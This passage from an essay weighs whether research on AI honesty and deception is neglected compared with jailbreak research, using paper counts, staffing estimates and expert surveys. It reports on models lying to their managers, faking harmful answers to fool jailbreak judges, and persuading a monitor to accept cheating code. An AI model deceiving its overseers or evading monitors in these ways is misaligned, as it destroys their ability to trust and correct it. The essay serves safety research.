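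### Counting the papers

Silva and Oduro assigned each paper one main topic, so their count of 14 is a poor measure of honesty research as a whole. A paper on probes for lies would probably count as interpretability. Training games such as debate would fall under scalable oversight, and work on truthfulness belongs to a separate class that also covers reliability and explanation. The count also leaves out sources such as preprints and company posts, where much of the work described above appeared. Much jailbreak research appeared there too, so including these sources wouldn't necessarily change the ratio.

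The estimate depends most on how many interpretability papers concern honesty. Silva and Oduro do not report this number for their 761 interpretability papers, so the middle rows of this table show the results for two possible shares.

| What counts as honesty research | Papers | Red-teaming papers for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception only | 14 | 30 |
| The same, plus 5% of interpretability | 52 | 8 |
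| The same, plus 20% of interpretability | 166 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus all of interpretability | 775 | 0.5 |

Honesty research would equal red-teaming only if more than half of the interpretability papers were about honesty. This is very unlikely, because much interpretability research is about how models represent or compute things in general. A share between those in the two middle rows seems more plausible, but getting a real figure would require reading the abstracts with this question in mind.

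Including factual accuracy would raise the total again, by an unknown amount. Silva and Oduro did not publish the size of the class that contains truthfulness. Their comparison with Roytburg and Miller's list implies that the class has at least 800 papers, but these include work on image-recognition systems and on explaining narrower models. Chu and colleagues' sample had a little under half as many papers on hallucination as on jailbreaks. A paper on hallucination may help make models truthful without addressing whether they say what they believe.

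### Counting the people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the source of the online catalogue's figures, estimates how many people worked full-time on each line of research in the year to November 2025 and lists papers and posts for each.

| Line of research | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception | 30–80 | 13 |
| Tests for scheming | 30–60 | 7 |
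| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Tests for deliberate underperformance | 10–50 | 9 |
| **Honesty and deception, total** | **100–280** | **49** |
| Red-teaming | over 100 | 57 |
| Safeguards such as misuse classifiers | over 100 | 6 |
| **Attacks and safeguards, total** | **over 200** | **63** |

These totals are much closer than the conference counts, but neither is a true headcount. The same people and papers can appear in several rows. Liars' Bench, for example, is listed under both deception tests and lie detectors, so the honesty total is probably too high. Red-teaming also includes some studies of deception, such as experiments in which models act against their employers. But Arb Research excluded work on misuse, the main concern of many jailbreak researchers, and set no upper limit on either figure for attacks and safeguards.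 The true gap in staff is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

The gap in full-time researchers is still unlikely to be as large as the 30-to-1 gap in papers. Even if only 50 people worked full-time on honesty, that ratio would require 1,500 on red-teaming. The gap in papers may be larger partly because people who work on deception publish less at the big conferences. Wang and colleagues' comparison, for instance, appeared on Anthropic's research blog.

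The staffing total also depends on what counts as honesty research. Arb Research puts tests of honesty, including MASK, in a miscellaneous group of 20 to 50 people who also study flattery and resistance to being shut down. Adding that group gives a total of 120 to 330. Adding two large areas of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, would bring it to between 270 and 630, again with some people counted twice.

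All these figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each topic, were not specialists in most of them and relied on public information. A reader found that an early version gave three papers titles that did not exist, an error since corrected. The reviewers estimate that the field as a whole is growing by about 20% a year, while Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than doubled in 2025. The two sources must be measuring different groups of people, or people who publish at very different rates.

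The review gives few funding amounts, so it can't show how much funders spend on each subject. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) all fund both lie-detector research and red-teaming. FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that detecting deception from a model's internal activity needs much more investment. FAR.AI does this research itself, so it could benefit from that investment. After its 2026 workshop, it offered to fund other researchers to build the test datasets that participants had ranked highest, but it didn't announce a budget.

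## Does the size of the jailbreak literature show that honesty research is neglected?

The size of the jailbreak literature is good evidence that jailbreak research is crowded, but weaker evidence that honesty research is neglected. One more researcher would do about 30 times as much good on honesty as on jailbreaks by the narrowest count of papers. The difference is only two or three times by broader counts and staffing estimates, and it may disappear. A modest difference in the importance or difficulty of the two problems would then determine where another researcher would do more good.

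### The argument from neglect

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Jailbreaks and dishonesty matter about equally, and researchers can make progress on them about equally easily.
2. Returns to effort diminish, so each researcher who joins a field adds less than the one before.
3. Far more effort goes into jailbreaks than into honesty.
4. Therefore the next researcher will do more good by working on honesty.

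Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but several people have defended parts of it. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* supports the second premise, warning that jailbreaks have only "a small probability of taking you somewhere meaningful". FAR.AI's post *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls methods that read a model's internal activity "under-explored relative to their potential". But the post compares these methods with black-box monitoring, in which another model checks the outputs, not with jailbreak research.

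*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post from November 2025, argues that researchers and funders are likely to overlook problems that leaders and policymakers find hard to grasp. Honesty research seems more likely than jailbreak research to be neglected for this reason, because a well-told lie is harder to notice than a chatbot giving out a weapon recipe.

### Putting numbers on it

Suppose the value of the research on a problem is w × ln(E). Here E is the total effort so far, and w reflects how important and how tractable the problem is. Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount of value, and one more unit of effort adds w/E. The next researcher does more good on honesty if

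w(honesty) / E(honesty) > w(jailbreaks) / E(jailbreaks)

If w is the same for both problems, only the ratio of efforts matters. Silva and Oduro counted 422 papers on red-teaming and 14 on scheming and deception, a ratio of about 30. Doubling jailbreak research would have to be worth more than 30 times as much as doubling honesty research to reverse the conclusion.

This break-even figure depends on how one measures effort. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) provide another measure in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found ten on robustness and three on honest AI. Their robustness category is wider than jailbreaks because it also includes failures on unusual inputs that aren't attacks.

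The break-even figure also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of effort instead of the logarithm, returns diminish more slowly and the figure is the square root of the effort ratio.

| Measure of effort | Jailbreaks | Honesty | Break-even (logarithm) | Break-even (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, scheming and deception only | 422 | 14 | 30 | 5.5 |
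| The same, plus 5% of interpretability | 422 | 52 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus 20% of interpretability | 422 | 166 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Papers from three companies | 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Full-time staff, low estimate for honesty | over 200 | 100 | over 2 | over 1.4 |
| Full-time staff, high estimate for honesty | over 200 | 280 | over 0.7 | over 0.8 |

The case that honesty research is neglected is overwhelming only in the top row, which leaves out most research on lie detectors. In the other rows, the conclusion would still hold if the two fields differed slightly in importance, but not if they differed greatly.

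The break-even figures based on staffing are probably too low, because Arb Research's estimates leave out many jailbreak researchers. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people work on the teams that train models after their initial training on text. These teams do some refusal training, but they also train models to be honest, so they don't clearly count toward either jailbreak or honesty research.

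Both curves are drawn with returns that diminish from the start. Returns can rise at first in a young field, because one good dataset or reliable test can make everyone's later work more productive. The next few honesty researchers could therefore do more good than the formula implies if they build such tools, and less if they have to work without them.

### What experts think the two problems are worth

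O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 people invited took part. They rated their agreement with two statements about an area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

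| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.4 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.2 | 4 |

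The two areas closest to honesty scored at least as well as jailbreak defence on both survey questions, so the results give no reason to think that jailbreaks matter many times more. But the survey could not have shown such a difference, because a rating of 4 does not mean that a problem is twice as important as one rated 2. Even if it did, the product of the two ratings ranges only from 1 to 25, so two areas could differ by a factor of 25 at most, which is too little to offset a ratio of 30.

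The tractability ratings are more informative. Respondents rated how much an extra $10 million would achieve, so a good answer already allows for how crowded the field is. Dividing these ratings by the effort already going into each area would count neglect twice. Jailbreak defence and research on latent knowledge both averaged 3.25. If jailbreak defence were far more crowded, and otherwise just as easy, respondents should have expected the extra money to achieve less there.

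One explanation is that latent knowledge is harder to study, which cancels out the advantage of a less crowded field. O'Brien and colleagues list it among eight areas that respondents considered highly important but that probably need larger and longer programmes. Another explanation is that respondents did not see jailbreak defence as crowded, perhaps because most of the crowding is in attacks. Tests for deception scored one point higher on tractability. However, only four to eight people rated each of these areas, and the survey encouraged people to rate areas they had expertise in, so the differences could easily be due to chance or to people favouring their own subjects.

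### Work that companies do not publish

Companies do a lot of research that they never publish, so the number of papers is an imperfect measure of effort. But this may strengthen the argument that honesty research is neglected. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have a particular reason to keep robustness research private, since publishing it could help attackers. They conclude that robustness may be "even less neglected" than the number of papers suggests.

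Companies keep some honesty research private too. FAR.AI says that companies may have internal evidence about how well their monitoring works, and that outside researchers are building honesty tests without knowing which ones the companies already have. Outsiders can't tell which field has more unpublished work, so counting that work could widen or narrow the gap between the two fields.

Delaney and colleagues also considered which subjects companies were likely to leave alone in future. They looked at whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They named three subjects with few or no papers where they did not expect companies' incentives to improve much:

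- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- safety in systems where several AIs interact
- AI systems designed to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs about their behaviour

Honest AI was not on this list, although it had only three papers. Delaney and colleagues note that a hospital needs strong guarantees that an AI will give its real diagnosis and not the one the doctor wants to hear. This gives a company that hopes to sell to hospitals a commercial reason to work on honesty, so a funder can't assume the work will go undone.

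### Neglected compared with what?

Jailbreak research is an unusually large field, so most other subjects look small beside it. The median among Silva and Oduro's 19 safety topics was 19 papers. Scheming and deception ranked twelfth with 14, so even by the narrowest count, honesty research is close to the typical size for a safety topic.

AI control, which is research on getting useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developers, had only two papers. The formula that gives honesty a 30 to 1 advantage over jailbreaks also implies that the next researcher would do seven times as much good on control as on honesty. Scalable oversight had 113 papers. If honesty had 14, it was eight times less crowded than oversight, but if it had 166, it was more crowded.

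The counts for these topics have the same weaknesses as the count for honesty, since Silva and Oduro may have listed some control research under monitoring or safeguards. Two papers are too few for a precise ratio, but they are enough to show that the argument from neglect does not apply only to honesty. Anyone who accepts that argument because there are only 14 papers on honesty should favor control even more, unless they have a reason to think control is less important or less tractable. In the expert survey, control scored lower than tests for deception but higher than latent knowledge.

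The right comparison depends on who is choosing. A jailbreak researcher with an offer to join a lie-detection project needs to compare only those two options. A funder who could support any safety research needs to compare honesty research with every other area, because it could be less crowded than jailbreak research and still more crowded than the others.

The answer also depends on which researchers one counts. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author described honest AI as well known among people in AI safety, and adversarial robustness as well known in machine learning generally. They used the phrase "extremely neglected" only for other subjects, such as moral decision-making and making AI systems averse to seeking power. Machine learning is a far bigger field than AI safety, so there can be few papers on a subject even if it is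 popular among safety researchers.

### Present harm and paying customers

People already try to misuse chatbots, and companies lose money when a jailbreak embarrasses them or, as with Fable 5, leads a government to restrict a product. Jailbreak research might deserve more effort for that reason. In the formula, present harm raises w for jailbreaks.

Commercial demand, by contrast, can make a problem a worse choice for outside funders, even when the problem is serious. If customers will pay for a safer product, companies will fund the research whether or not anybody else does, so a charity or public agency that pays for the same work may only replace money a company would have spent. Delaney and colleagues expected robustness to be key to selling AI for high-stakes uses.

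*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* goes further and argues that solving a visible problem can do harm. If leaders hold back powerful AI until the visible problems are solved, solving them brings its release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. The US government did hold back Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. But companies regularly release models that testers have jailbroken, which suggests that visible problems delay AI less than the argument requires. Preventing misuse also protects people in the meantime.

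Dishonesty does some harm now as well. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made a profitable trade on inside information and then gave its manager a made-up explanation. Chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear.

FAR.AI is more worried about a future case in which a model develops goals its developers don't want, deceives them during safety tests, and causes harm after its release, perhaps by corrupting the training data of later models. If developers could detect the lies during testing, they could change the training and try again. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *why do so many think deception in ai is important* makes the related argument that developers increasingly want AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and that an assistant that answers honestly is far more useful for this.

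These arguments could justify a much higher w for honesty than for jailbreaks, because every other safety test is less reliable if the model can lie during it. How much higher depends on how likely one thinks models are to deceive their developers during tests. People who think this unlikely can reasonably put misuse first, and counting papers will not settle their disagreement with people who think it likely.

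### Is honesty harder to study?

Honesty research may also be small because good evidence about what a model believes is hard to get.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In different settings, a model contradicted a belief it had stated earlier, hid an ability, agreed with a user's mistake, or gave a false account of how it had reached an answer. They first labelled the lies using simple signs, such as a change of answer under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers, and about a quarter changed. Many apparent cases of flattery turned out to be random changes of answer.

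The team then trained models to recognize lies. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. More varied training data did not help. The detectors seemed to have learned superficial features of each setting, such as what it looks like when a model claims it can't do something.

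Hopkins and colleagues suggest several explanations, some of which cast doubt on the labels as well as the detectors. A model may not know why it gave an answer, so its false explanation may be a guess rather than a lie. A model that plays a company spokesman may also "believe" different things in that role. If so, some examples were wrongly labelled as lies, and a better detector would have scored worse on them.

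On the other hand, asking a larger model whether the AI in a conversation had lied worked very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. These scores may be too high, because GPT-5 had also read the conversations when it reviewed the labels, and two language models may make similar mistakes. Still, researchers have simple methods to start from. They can also choose settings where the truth is clear. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants recommended games such as Liar's Poker, where the rules and the cards show who is bluffing.

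Jailbreak researchers also have trouble with measurement, because their judges disagree about which answers are harmful. Honesty is probably harder to measure, but how much that matters depends on the number of honesty papers. If there are only 14, honesty research could be ten times less productive than jailbreak research at the same level of effort and still be the better choice, but if there are 166, being three times less productive would be enough to make jailbreak research the better choice.

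### When a jailbroken model lies

Jailbreaks and honesty, treated so far as separate problems, can overlap when a model responds to a harmful request with a convincing answer that it has deliberately made wrong. For example, it might give a recipe that uses nonexistent chemicals. A jailbreak judge would probably record this as a successful attack, even though the attacker got nothing useful and the model lied.

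Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied this in more than 80 models. They first gave the models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply, with arguments and examples for each. Many models often chose to pretend. GPT-5 almost never did, while Google's Gemini models did so more often the newer and larger they were. Neither a model's general capability nor its rate of lying on MASK reliably predicted its choice.

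The team then told models to write fake harmful answers and tested them on eight automated judges, including those from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The fakes fooled all of them, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Even StrongREJECT's judge failed to detect that a detailed, confident answer was wrong.

Probes on the models' activations did much better. The team trained them on true facts that a model had been told to present either honestly or dishonestly. In three models with about 32 billion parameters each, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

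That result alone could mean that the probes were detecting harmful subjects rather than lies. To rule this out, the team used maths problems reworded to sound harmful. If a model could solve the harmless version but got the harmful-sounding one wrong after instructions to deceive, the mistake was probably deliberate. The probes distinguished these mistakes from correct answers well in the larger models but poorly in the smaller ones. In one model, strengthening or weakening the pattern that the probe had found moved the share of deliberate mistakes between 5% and 96%.

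The study does not show how often models fake answers in ordinary use, because the researchers either told the models to do so or offered it as an option. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models that seemed to comply with a jailbreak while giving a safe answer. The team could test its probes only on open-weight models. On the maths problems, GPT-5 read the models' written reasoning and detected deception about as well as the probes did, so access to the models' internals may not be necessary while models still reason openly.

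Fake answers can also work as a defence. When Panfilov and colleagues ran a version of the automated attack GCG against a model instructed to give fake answers, the attack appeared to succeed almost at once, but the probe classified 96% of the "harmful" answers as fake. An attacker who gets no refusals has no signal for improving the attack and may not realize that the answers are useless. The team still advises developers against encouraging this behaviour, because a model that learns to deceive attackers may start deceiving other people. The defence may also fail once attackers begin checking whether the answers work.

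Fake answers from models make some attack success rates too high, and they make it harder to tell whether a new model is less safe or just better at lying to attackers. Better lie detection would therefore make jailbreak results more trustworthy, and this benefit grows with the number of results. The size of the jailbreak literature is thus a reason to value honesty research, whether or not that research is neglected.

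### Do lie detectors have to withstand attack?

Honesty research may also need methods from jailbreak research if developers use lie detectors during training, because training may find a detector's weaknesses much as an automated attack finds a chatbot's. A developer who only tests finished models needs a detector that catches the lies those models happen to tell.

Cundy's experiments, in which poor detectors made models deceptive, also suggest how accurate a detector has to be. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a model lied less than 25% of the time when trained with a detector that caught more than 80% of lies, and more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60 to 70%. The likely reason is that models learn to avoid detection from the lies a detector misses,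 and a good detector misses few.

FAR.AI expects probes to hold up better than monitors that read a model's output. A model can easily change what it writes, but it needs its internal representations to do its work, so hiding them tends to make it less capable. In one FAR.AI demonstration, a model that cheated on programming problems persuaded a weaker monitoring model that its solutions were acceptable, even though the monitor had instructions to look for this kind of cheating. This closely resembles a jailbreak, except that the attacker is a model and the target is the model monitoring it.

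The most useful practice honesty researchers can borrow from jailbreak research is testing a defence with attacks designed to beat it. One group at FAR.AI's workshop recommended training models to fool a monitor, then reporting which kinds of pressure the monitor withstood rather than just whether it passed or failed. People who have broken chatbot defences already know how to do this kind of work.

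This overlap reduces the advantage of switching to honesty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each jailbreak paper contributes 5% as much to honesty as an honesty paper does. The 422 red-teaming papers then count as another 21 honesty papers, for a total of 35, and each new jailbreak paper helps honesty a little too. The advantage of the next honesty paper over the next jailbreak paper becomes

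(1/35) ÷ (1/422 + 0.05/35) ≈ 7.5

Even a small overlap cuts the ratio from 30 to 7.5. The true overlap must vary a lot between papers. A new method for attacking defences that adapt could help test lie detectors, but another role-play prompt for GPT-4 would contribute almost nothing.
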